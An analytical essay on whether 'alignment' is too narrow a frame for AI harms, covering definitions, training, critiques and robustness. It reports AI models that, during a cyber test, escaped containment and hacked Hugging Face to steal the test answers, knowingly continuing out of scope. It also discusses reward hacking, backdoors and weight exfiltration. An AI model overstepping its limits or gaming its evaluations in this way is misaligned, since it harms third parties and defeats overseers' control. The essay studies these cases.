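# Is Alignment Too Narrow a Frame for the Problems of Training and Deploying AI?

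## What alignment means and how models are trained for it

Alignment, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the property of a system that tries to do what a chosen person, group or set of principles wants. The alignment problem is how to build such systems. The word came into use around 2014 among researchers who feared that a future machine, far more capable than its makers, would pursue some goal of its own with disastrous results. AI companies now also use it for the everyday work of making chatbots helpful and well behaved. Critics accept that the problem is real but say that it covers only part of what goes wrong when people train and deploy AI. For example, an attacker may trick an aligned system, a criminal may use it, or it may reveal one person's medical history to another. The strength of this criticism depends partly on what "alignment" means, which the people who work on it have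 never agreed on.

### From raw text to a finished product

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on computers. Nobody writes out the rules they use to answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

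Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each next word or word fragment from the ones before it. It picks up grammar, facts and programming, but no particular tendency to help anyone. OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared in 2020, came more or less straight from this stage, and the essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes what using it was like. Asking for the French for "apple" worked less well than typing a short list of fruit with their translations, ending with "Apple" and an arrow, which GPT-3 would complete with "Pomme". GPT-3 was able to translate the word, but it treated a plain request as more text to continue, so it might follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

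Alignment methods act mainly in the next stage, post-training. Developers usually start by having people write good answers to sample requests, which the model learns to imitate. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a video game the score can serve as the reward. No such score exists for a helpful answer, so developers build one out of human opinion. Raters look at two answers to the same request and choose the better, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to give any answer a number, r. The usual formula ties the numbers to the choices like this:

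P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either one, and if answer A leads by two points, they should choose it about 88% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers generally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model only estimates what people like, so training hard enough to raise its scores will produce answers that score highly without being any good.

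Developers can also base rewards on written principles, such as that an answer should not help anyone build a weapon. A language model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. Other rewards depend on results that a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests. These mostly build skill, so post-training is not the same as alignment training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

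Deployment is the last stage. The developer, or a business that buys access, gives the model standing instructions and tools such as web search. It also adds safeguards, including filters on inputs and outputs, rules about who may use the model, and monitoring for abuse. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining protections across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. A filter that blocks a recipe for nerve gas works regardless of what the model tends to write. Building such a filter does not count as alignment work under the best-known definition of alignment.

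### Meaning well and doing well

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published that definition in April 2018. He wrote that an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The operator is one kind of principal, the general term for whoever the system is meant to serve. The analogy is to a human assistant who works as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. Such an assistant can misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or be wrong about the employer's tastes without being any less aligned, because the word describes motive, not knowledge or skill.

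In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples for an employer, believing that the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant was misaligned if alignment means aiming at the particular thing the employer wants (the *de re* reading), since that thing was oranges. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading, in which an aligned assistant aims at "whatever my employer wants", so this assistant was aligned but mistaken. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to call and ask, and might misjudge that too. Christiano, the best-known advocate of this definition, allowed that an aligned system might even build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one, so alignment in this sense does not guarantee safety.

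The term "intent alignment" came to distinguish this reading from others. Christiano used it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where the standard bad case was a system whose goals conflict with humanity's, such as one that pursues paperclips rather than human flourishing.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained what was new in Christiano's definition by comparing two ways of dividing the task of getting AI to do what people want. Researchers had mostly split it into specifying which behaviour is good (definition) and then building a machine that produces it (optimisation). Christiano proposed first building a system that is trying to help (motivation) and then making it able enough to succeed (competence).

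Shah preferred the second split, mainly because small errors under it are likely to do less harm. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had described the danger in the first in 2014. If a system optimises over n variables but its objective mentions only k of them, it will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values, and the result can be terrible if people care about one of those. A scheduler told to minimise only delivery times and fuel will cut drivers' sleep whenever that reduces either. A small omission in the definition can therefore do great harm, whereas a helper with good motives and a small gap in skill will more likely make a small mistake. Shah also pointed out that people do manage to be sincerely helpful to one another, whereas nobody can write down the best possible behaviour for achieving someone's goals. Shah acknowledged that the second split was informal, lacking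 anything like the mathematics of expected utility, and that hardly anyone had yet worked within it.

The informality of this definition can make it unclear whether a system is aligned. For example, a system could infer its user's wishes from the user's behaviour but start from a false assumption about how people make choices, and so arrive at an entirely wrong goal. One observer could call it a well-meaning system that made an error, while another could say it is pursuing something unrelated to what the user wants. Nothing in its code determines which description is correct. Christiano conceded that the definition was "extremely imprecise" and that a system's motive cannot simply be the objective of its training. Evolution, for instance, selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not set out to maximise it.

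A second difficulty is about priorities. Helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems both count as competence problems under Shah's distinction, and Christiano had originally described problems outside the definition as much less urgent. In the discussion that followed, Christiano withdrew the remark and accepted that a definition is a bad way to rank research. Christiano's remaining claim, that the category is useful only for discussing different kinds of problems separately, is much more modest and easier to defend.

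### What the system should aim at

The phrase "trying to do what the operator wants" doesn't explain what "wants" means. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, addresses this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguishes the technical task of encoding values or principles in a system so that it reliably acts on them from the normative task of deciding which values or principles to encode. The paper discusses six possible targets for the normative task, most of them introduced to fix a problem with the one before.

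The simplest approach is to align a system with its instructions, but it may follow them too literally. A system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Aligning a system with the person's intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a very fast system would face choices about which nobody had formed an intention. It might instead learn revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour. But many different goals fit the same behaviour. A man who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people would want in rare events such as emergencies. Preferences can also be a poor guide because people choose things that harm them, wish to control how others live, or have learned from hardship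 to want very little.

Gabriel's next candidate is informed preferences, what a person would want if rational and well informed. Following these would avoid the person's mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. A system that served people's interests, meaning their objective well-being, would not help them harm themselves. But something can be in my interest even if I have no right to do it, as stealing may be. The last candidate is values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours principles based on values, which can combine some obedience to the user with limits for the sake of others. The hard part is deciding who chooses the principles. Gabriel argues that the task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose them, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

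Gabriel also doubts that engineers can solve the technical task first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward over time. It therefore suits moral theories that also maximise a total, such as utilitarianism, better than it suits rights, which forbid certain acts however large the benefit.

Current practice is closest to preferences, in the middle of Gabriel's list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that efforts to align language models rely heavily on human preferences, but reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence about the values, norms and reasons from which people construct them, and so as a proxy for the target. Values are a difficult target too, though. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024)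 objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put into practice, and defines them more narrowly as the criteria a person uses in choosing, other than those that only serve some further end. Researchers can at least ask people about choices they made using such criteria.

Christiano's and Gabriel's views are compatible because Christiano asks whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants, while Gabriel asks what it should try to do. A developer could succeed at either task and fail at the other. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes the word "aimability" for making systems do what their owners intend, good or bad, and "goalcraft" for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes.

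### Judging a system by its effects

The broad reading defines alignment by outcomes rather than motives. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, defined the subject as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, counted several methods as alignment work even though they don't change a system's motives. These included limiting a system's abilities and "boxing" it, which means cutting it off from the outside world. The researchers wanted people to focus on the result and not discard a useful method because it didn't fit a definition.

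This reading is now called outcome alignment, and a system can have either outcome alignment or intent alignment without the other. The assistant who bought apples had the right intent but produced the wrong outcome. A hostile system in a box it cannot escape might do only good, and would then be outcome-aligned despite its hostile intent.

Christiano thought the broad definition was close to useless because nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes. Research on fairness would count as alignment, and so would making a model better at predicting the world. This is a strong objection if the word is meant to mark out a speciality. Even Arbital's *AI alignment* leans towards a narrower definition in places, comparing alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction once it is built. But the broad definition matters a good deal to the critics' case,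 because if alignment means good outcomes, it covers every harm by definition.

### How the word spread

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the concern before the term "alignment" was in use, warning in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. MIRI used to call the problem "Friendly AI". Its draft research agenda still used that phrase on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a participant in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. Russell wrote of "value alignment" in the same month. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls Russell suggesting the term to the institute, but Russell denied coining it when asked at a public event. MIRI left out "value" so that people would not mistake learning values for the whole problem.

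Another thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the term's later history. Christiano had been writing about "AI control" and switched to "alignment" between 2016 and 2018, using it in the narrow sense. Shah used it in a newsletter title in April 2018, and an online research forum took it as its name that July. One contributor had seen Yudkowsky and others recommend "alignment" over "safety", apparently because "alignment" left out the other ethical and security concerns about AI that "safety" had come to include.

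GPT-3 then gave the term a commercial meaning. The model clearly could translate and summarise but would not reliably do so on request, and post-training turned models like it into products that anyone could use. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how the problem went from dismissed to central almost overnight, and also warns that the word "alignment" makes AI look safer than it is. Researchers began to use the word to mean getting language models to do what we want. That is not quite Christiano's sense, since a model can fail to do what we want merely because it does not know how.

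### Why the choice of frame matters

A frame is a way of describing a field's problem that determines which questions count as central and which methods people try. The apple errand, for example, can be accurately described in terms of whether the assistant meant well or whether the employer got the right fruit. A researcher who asks about the assistant's motives will find nothing to fix and turn to assistants with worse ones. A researcher who asks about the fruit will see a shopping list and a limit on what the assistant can spend as parts of the solution.

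Christiano's definition of alignment deliberately excludes boxing, while MIRI's included it so that nobody would neglect it. Google DeepMind treats misalignment as one of four areas of risk, so its planning includes the other three from the start. A narrow definition makes clear which problems alignment researchers are not working on, but other people then have to work on them, with separate staff and money. A laboratory or government that regards solving alignment as the whole task has little reason to provide those resources.

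## The argument that alignment leaves problems out

The case for calling alignment too narrow a frame comes down to three premises:

1. A frame for the problems of training and deploying AI should cover the main ways in which these activities harm or wrong people.
2. Alignment covers only whether a system is trying to do what its principal wants.
3. Some of the main harms and wrongs would remain even if every system were trying to do that.

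If all three premises are true, the frame is too narrow. The first premise mentions wrongs as well as harms because a company that copies someone's medical file without permission wrongs that person even if no harm results. Without the word "main", the argument would be trivial, because any well-meaning system will make some mistakes and nobody expects a frame to cover every one.

Some defenders of alignment say that a frame only needs to identify the most urgent part of a field. Others expect that a model with good values would also be robust, discreet and hard to misuse. The argument that alignment leaves problems out fails if no problems would remain once systems had the right intentions, so it makes sense to start with particular problems that might remain.

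### Five cases

- An agent that runs a power grid overloads a line that it did not know was faulty.
- A user asks a chatbot for help with a weapon.
- A developer trains a model on data that include a patient's medical record.
- A developer trains a model on a novel without a licence.
- Several shops use pricing agents, each of which serves its owner, and together the agents raise prices.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes the power-grid case. The agent doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, which burns out and cuts the power. Much like Christiano's assistant with the apples, the agent wants what the grid's operator wants but lacks one fact. Better motives would not have helped, but an up-to-date maintenance record or a device that caps the load on each line would have.

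In the weapon case, whether an aligned system helps depends on whose wishes it is meant to serve. If it serves the user, it helps, and the more faithfully it does so, the worse the result. If it serves a developer who forbids such help, it refuses. Researchers at Anthropic take the developer's side in their 2026 work on how models fail. They count "harmful compliance", in which a model follows a harmful request, alongside cases in which a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions. But following the developer's wishes protects people only when the system can tell what the user is trying to do. A user who splits the job into innocent-looking questions may get answers from a system that would have refused the full request.

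A model can reveal a patient's record without anyone intending it. Suppose a user asks for a sample discharge letter and the model reproduces a real one, including the patient's name, because nothing marked that text as private. The user wanted a sample, the developer wanted a helpful answer, and the model was trying to give one. The patient might also object that someone copied the record into a dataset at all.

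When the developer copies the novel, there is no trained system yet, so there are no intentions to align. Even if the trained model does exactly what its developer and users want, the developer may still have owed the novelist a fee, because that depends on the developer's conduct rather than the model's motives.

Suppose each of the pricing agents learns that its owner earns more when it matches rivals' price increases than when it undercuts them. Customers would pay more, but the owners would be satisfied, and an inspector who examined the agents one at a time would find each doing its job.

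The table shows whether a system can be involved in the harm and still count as aligned, under three readings of the word.

| Case | Aligned to the user's intent | Aligned to the developer's intent | Aligned to good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty power line | Yes | Yes | No |
| Help with a weapon | Yes | Only if it does not see the purpose | No |
| Patient's record | Yes | Yes, unless it recognises the record as private | No, once the record gets out |
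| Unlicensed novel | Yes | Yes | Unclear, because the copying came before the system |
| Pricing agents | Yes | Yes, unless the developer forbids it | No for the group, unclear for each agent |

If alignment means serving the user (the system's principal), an aligned system can still cause all five harms. The weapon's victims, the patient, the novelist and the shoppers are not principals, so alignment in this sense protects them only as far as the principal cares about them. The grid operator is a principal but is harmed anyway, because the failure there was one of knowledge.

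Treating the developer rather than the user as the principal helps with the weapon and perhaps with the record, but only if the system understands what it is dealing with. The broad definition is attractive because judging by outcomes covers nearly everything. It is still unclear whether it covers the novel, because Yudkowsky's version concerns the outcomes of *running* a system, and the copying was finished before anyone ran it.

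The five invented cases show that a system can pass the test of intent while someone gets hurt, and that this can happen for quite different reasons. They cannot show that the harms alignment leaves out are among the main ones, because that depends on how often those harms happen and how bad they are.

### Lists on which alignment is one item

Some safety researchers have long treated alignment as one problem among several. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a machine learning (ML) research programme in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

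In "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", robustness means withstanding attackers and rare events, such as a self-driving car meeting a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or printed on somebody's shirt. Monitoring means detecting malicious use and finding out what a model can do and when to trust it. For example, when a model gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain 70% of the time. Operators also need ways to find a "backdoor", a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when an attacker's chosen trigger appears. Alignment means building models that represent human values and safely pursue them, though these values are hard to specify. Systemic safety concerns a model's surroundings, and includes using machine learning to defend computers against intruders and to help institutions make better decisions.

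These problems overlap. Training exploits a reward model's errors much as an attacker would, so Hendrycks and colleagues treat robust reward models as part of the solution to a problem they list under alignment. Security can matter just as much for an aligned system, because an intruder who takes over its computer can make it serve someone else. The four headings divide up research, but a single accident can easily fall under several of them.

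Another common scheme sorted risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen. Krueger also thought the word leads people to conclude that developers should simply be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Rohin Shah disagreed about the word. Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" makes it sound as though no particular person or organisation was at fault.

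The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test for both views. Hendrycks and colleagues used it as an example of competitive pressure, since Boeing accepted an unsafe design to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing deserves the blame, but the pressure to take the shortcut would have remained even if Boeing had behaved better. Classifying risks only as accidents or misuse leaves out that pressure.

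Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, was the lead author of the 2025 paper, which does include it. The paper defines the AGI (artificial general intelligence) in its title as a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas, each with a different cause.

| Area | What happens | What drives it | In the paper's scope? |
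|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | Incentives, culture and the like | No |

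The paper groups risks that call for similar remedies, so cyberattacks and biological weapons are not areas of their own. Two cyberattacks could do identical damage to the same hospital but call for different remedies. If a hacker carries out the attack with the help of an obedient model, the developer should restrict access to dangerous abilities and watch for suspicious accounts. If a model attacks unprompted, the developer needs better oversight in training and should treat the model like an employee who may be working against the company. The paper does not claim that its areas are separate or complete. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to smuggle out a copy of its weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

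They set mistakes and structural risks aside for practical reasons. With mistakes, nobody is trying to defeat the precautions, so ordinary safety engineering works well: testing the system, releasing it in stages, checking its actions before they take effect, and keeping it away from decisions where one error could be catastrophic. Making the system more capable also helps. The paper covers only harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and a burnt-out power line is far less serious than that. Each structural risk tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which an AI company can't supply by itself. They do expect alignment research to help a little with these risks, since regulators could set loosely worded standards if developers knew how to train models to follow them.

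Shah and colleagues also make a point that strongly favours the critics. Examining a model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on a given input, but identifying threats from misuse, mistakes or structural risks requires looking at where and how people are using it. A company that thought only about alignment would tend to study its models and neglect the settings in which people use them.

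The paper's "misalignment" differs somewhat from the absence of intent alignment. It covers harms that the system "knows" about, meaning that their cause lies somewhere in the system or its training. A lending model that has learned to reject applicants from a minority is therefore misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a wish to hurt anyone. A chatbot that jokes about death when it has no information that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake instead. On this definition, a model that recites a patient's record might well count as misaligned, since the cause lies in its training data.

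Neither list has a heading for privacy or for rights over training data. The omission is understandable, because Hendrycks and colleagues were mainly concerned with long-term risks and rare, extreme ones, and Shah and colleagues with severe ones. But a frame that adds three headings to alignment can evidently still be incomplete.

### Ill-defined, unsolvable and insufficient

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November, Großmann (2026) makes a much more sweeping attack. He argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not be enough. Only the last claim bears on whether the frame is too narrow, because a vague and unreachable goal can still cover everything that matters.

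Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, calls alignment ill-defined because human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change. AI may itself change those values. If people who use AI every day grow more comfortable with machines that act on their own, the systems will have shifted the standard people use to judge them. Großmann considers Gabriel's proposal of a fair process for choosing principles, which Gabriel and Keeling made again in 2025. Großmann finds it more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but replies that somebody must still define the fair process. Großmann also responds to the suggestion that developers can manage conflicting aims without resolving them, arguing that managing them requires continual choices about values. Both replies are correct, but they only slightly weaken the case for alignment,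 because courts and hospitals also work to contested standards that shift over time.

The claim that alignment is unsolvable rests partly on theorems. No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, and even for simpler neural networks, checking can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. Training doesn't remove this limit, because it relies on finitely many examples and imperfect measures of what people want. Rare failures also add up, since a model that fails once in a million requests will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

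Großmann considers two counterarguments. The first is Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal in which a verifier checks a system against a formal specification, using a mathematical model of the world. Großmann responds that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model. The second is that approximate alignment may be good enough. Großmann accepts this for many uses but warns that rare failures can accumulate and spread from system to system. He also acknowledges that worst-case theorems don't rule out success with restricted systems. The paper establishes that no general certificate of alignment is available, which is a much weaker result than the word "unsolvable" suggests.

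For the claim about sufficiency, Großmann supposes that a system meets an agreed specification. In one example, predictive policing software sends more officers to a district, the officers record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send still more. This feedback loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Another example is a public body that receives comments or applications. Anyone could always have sent it hundreds, but the labour involved kept the number down. An AI system that helps everyone who asks removes that limit, and an office designed for the number people produce unaided can stop functioning. Großmann also cites experiments in which groups of agents behave worse than their individual members, but admits that none of these experiments shows that the members were perfectly aligned beforehand.

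Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose". Even if every system in a group is aligned, someone has to show separately that the group as a whole is aligned, and then that its dealings with people and institutions are too.

The paper answers three objections to this part of its case:

- **People and institutions stand between AI and its effects.** This is the view that AI is a "normal technology". Großmann agrees, but adds that institutions themselves change in response to AI and may create new risks as they do.
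- **Designers can build agents that avoid side effects**, for instance by having them preserve the ability to carry out other tasks later. Großmann replies that this helps in controlled settings and is much harder in an open society.
- **Alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every bad effect.** Großmann's answer is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which small effects will grow into catastrophes.

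The last reply is the weakest. It shows that an overlooked harm could become a disaster, but not that this happens often enough to change anyone's priorities. The policing example supports the critics much better because it describes a specific mechanism that requires no bad intention.

Großmann's main example of an organization that treats alignment as the whole task is MIRI, which called in 2026 for AI development to stop until the alignment problem is solved. But MIRI has traditionally used "alignment" to mean far more than a system's motives. If it still does, its demand may already include much of what Großmann thinks is missing.

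### Can a broader definition rescue the frame?

This suggests an easy reply for defenders of the alignment frame. The premise that alignment covers only what a system is trying to do rests on one definition, and they can define alignment by outcomes instead, which leaves out almost no problems.

Christiano objected that this definition takes in nearly everyone's work, even outside computing. In a 2018 online discussion, he pointed out that high-energy physics research would count as alignment research, because it could help a well-meaning system avoid accidentally destroying the world in an experiment. In the five cases, an electrical inspection, a copyright licence and a competition law would likewise become alignment methods. "Alignment" would mean little more than "turned out well", and a researcher who set out to work on it would not know where to begin.

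Großmann adds that the broad definition makes misalignment impossible to test for. If a bad result is itself proof of misalignment, then misalignment becomes a "catch-all explanation for failure". Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, and had done what its makers wanted. If transformers caused grave harm decades later, then under the broad definition the system would count as misaligned in retrospect. Negligence law avoids this by judging people on what they could have known when they acted, and Großmann similarly wants the target of alignment fixed in advance.

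Defenders can broaden alignment without defining it by outcomes, though. In the same 2018 discussion, Rob Bensinger of MIRI described alignment as finding a way to use very capable AI for some ambitious purposes without inadvertently causing anything the operators themselves would consider terrible. Such a system has to fail gracefully when something unforeseen happens, so a sufficiently disastrous version of the power-grid case would count as an alignment failure. Bensinger deliberately left out disagreements and coordination between people, which excludes the pricing agents and a user who really does want the weapon.

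Another option is to widen the set of people whose interests the system must respect. Gabriel does this by preferring to align AI with principles that protect others by limiting what a user can demand. Anthropic does it by counting harmful compliance as a failure. These definitions still identify a method, since a developer can train a model on principles and test whether it follows them.

So the premise defines alignment more narrowly than people now use the word. A moderately broad definition covers the weapon and perhaps the patient's record, but not the unlicensed novel or an ordinary fault that nobody told the agent about. It covers the pricing agents only if the principles forbid what they do and each agent can recognise that it is doing it. The critics are still right that alignment leaves some problems out, but it leaves out fewer than their premise implies.

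The narrow definition has drawbacks too. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who argued with Christiano about it at length, complained that it makes whatever it excludes look less urgent. Dai also expected that many readers would have learned the word "alignment" from MIRI, and so would hear of an "approach to alignment" and assume that it would solve far more than its author intended.

The excluded problems can be serious. Christiano listed several errors that would not count as alignment problems. In one, a system deciding how hard to fight for its users' values accepts a risk of extinction that they would have rejected on reflection. Christiano argued that people will face such problems whether or not they build AI, and that how much the problems matter has little to do with the usual reasons for caring about alignment. That justifies a separate name for them, but it does not address Dai's worry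 about how people understand the word "alignment". The best remedy for that is probably to publish the exclusions alongside the definition, as Shah and colleagues did with their four areas.

### The Hugging Face incident

An event in July 2026 shows how hard these distinctions are to apply. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Without being told to, the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

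METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, called the attack a "misalignment incident". Großmann recounts that agents recognised it was unintended but carried on. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that they should continue because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it".

The label fits METR's usual standard. At the time of writing, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope and on what it did to hide this. It does not score damage, so a harmless incident can rank high. The label also fits Google DeepMind's definition, because the agents knowingly acted against the developer's intent. OpenAI was both developer and user in this case, so no conflict between the two complicates the judgment.

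*The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the same event differently. It agrees that this was an alignment failure but says that the models did precisely what OpenAI asked, which was to score as well as possible. In Gabriel's terms, they followed their instructions and ignored the intentions behind them. This reading is too generous, because the agent's remark about scope suggests that the agent understood the intentions as well.

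Mogull then describes a failure of containment and a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work so that it could measure their full ability, and the remaining isolation failed. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an incident database entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, calls the event a "malfunction", a term that also applies to ordinary mechanical faults such as a faulty brake.

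OpenAI also took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hendrycks and colleagues would have classed this delay as a monitoring problem. The security specialist Joshua Saxe, quoted in Scientific American, considers such tests entirely normal but says the models have changed and are now powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

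Sound isolation alone would have prevented the break-in, and so would agents that stopped when they noticed they were out of scope, even with the isolation as weak as it was. "Misalignment incident" is therefore an accurate label, but anyone who read it as a full explanation would overlook better isolation as a remedy. Hugging Face, the injured party, had no say in either the models' training or their isolation.

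The label does have practical consequences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that the same destructive act can call for different remedies, depending on why the model did it. If the model was merely confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A model that acted deliberately will find a way round the filter, so the developer will need something stronger and more expensive. METR therefore wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind an incident and how training produced them. The Decoder reports that METR also wants them to ask which safeguards were active and whether copies of the model colluded. An investigator could learn about the motives by studying the model, but would have to ask OpenAI about the safeguards.

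## Robustness: when a well-intentioned system fails

The agent that overloaded a faulty power line was trying to do what the grid's operator wanted. What it lacked was robustness, the property of behaving correctly on whatever inputs a system meets, including unusual, shifted and hostile ones. Nobody can test for robustness without first fixing a standard of correct behaviour and a range of inputs. Different ranges give three forms of it:

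- Reliability is the probability of correct behaviour on ordinary inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data.
- Performance under distribution shift is that probability when the inputs come from a different distribution, such as a summer hotter than any in the data.
- Adversarial robustness is correct behaviour on the worst input that an opponent can produce within stated limits.

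A system can be robust in one way but not in others. Suppose an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake on one input in a million. It is very reliable, but an attacker who finds an input that causes a mistake can send it every day, and a heatwave might make similar inputs common.

### Small errors on ordinary inputs

Reliability matters more as systems take on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right with probability p will finish n independent steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To do so nine times out of ten, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better than this, and real errors may not be independent.

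In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants, and 18 models attempted every question six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. A stricter score credits a family only if the model gets all four questions right on four tries each, and on that score the same five models averaged 86%. The stricter score also separates models with similar single-try scores. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter score.

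Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they got at least one answer right in nearly every family. But one right answer in sixteen is a lenient test of ability. Averaged across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which looks more like inability than inconsistency.

The results also show that GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were not fully independent. If they had been, its 97.8% on single tries would have given it a strict score of about 70%. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it usually got wrong. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. The 37% calculation is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that repeats the same step 100 times, and more realistic for one whose steps all differ.

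Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning barely helped with these. Cutting the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision. Better motives would not help much either, since these errors don't come from pursuing the wrong goal.

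Models fail more often on these questions than in everyday use, because the set includes only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. People also made mistakes, with individual volunteers answering 91% of the original questions correctly without tools. Precautions against misuse can also make a system less reliable for other users. Safety systems blocked Claude Opus 5.5's answers on 1.6% of attempts at these harmless questions, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points.

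### Missing facts and wrong goals

When an agent fails on an unfamiliar input, the cause may be a gap in its knowledge or a goal that its developers didn't want. One way to find out is to give the agent the missing fact and see whether its behaviour changes. If the power-grid agent reroutes the current once someone tells it the line is faulty, it had the right goal and a robustness problem. If it still overloads the line because it has learned to sell as much electricity as possible, it is misaligned.

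The test works less well on a model that has generalised the wrong goal from its training. Suppose developers train an agent to run a power grid in a simulator where a control-room screen always shows the true state of the network, with green meaning that homes have power. Keeping homes supplied and keeping the screen green earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either goal. After deployment, a sensor jams and the screen stays green during a blackout. An agent that learned to keep homes supplied will respond when residents phone to complain, while one that learned to keep the screen green will do nothing, even after an engineer explains what has happened.

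This agent is misaligned by the missing-fact test. Its failure is also a typical case of distribution shift, because the agent behaved correctly until a pattern in its training data stopped holding. The obvious remedy is to add jammed sensors to the simulator, which is a standard robustness method, and here it would correct the agent's goal. Nobody could have told which goal the agent had by observing its behaviour before the sensor jammed.

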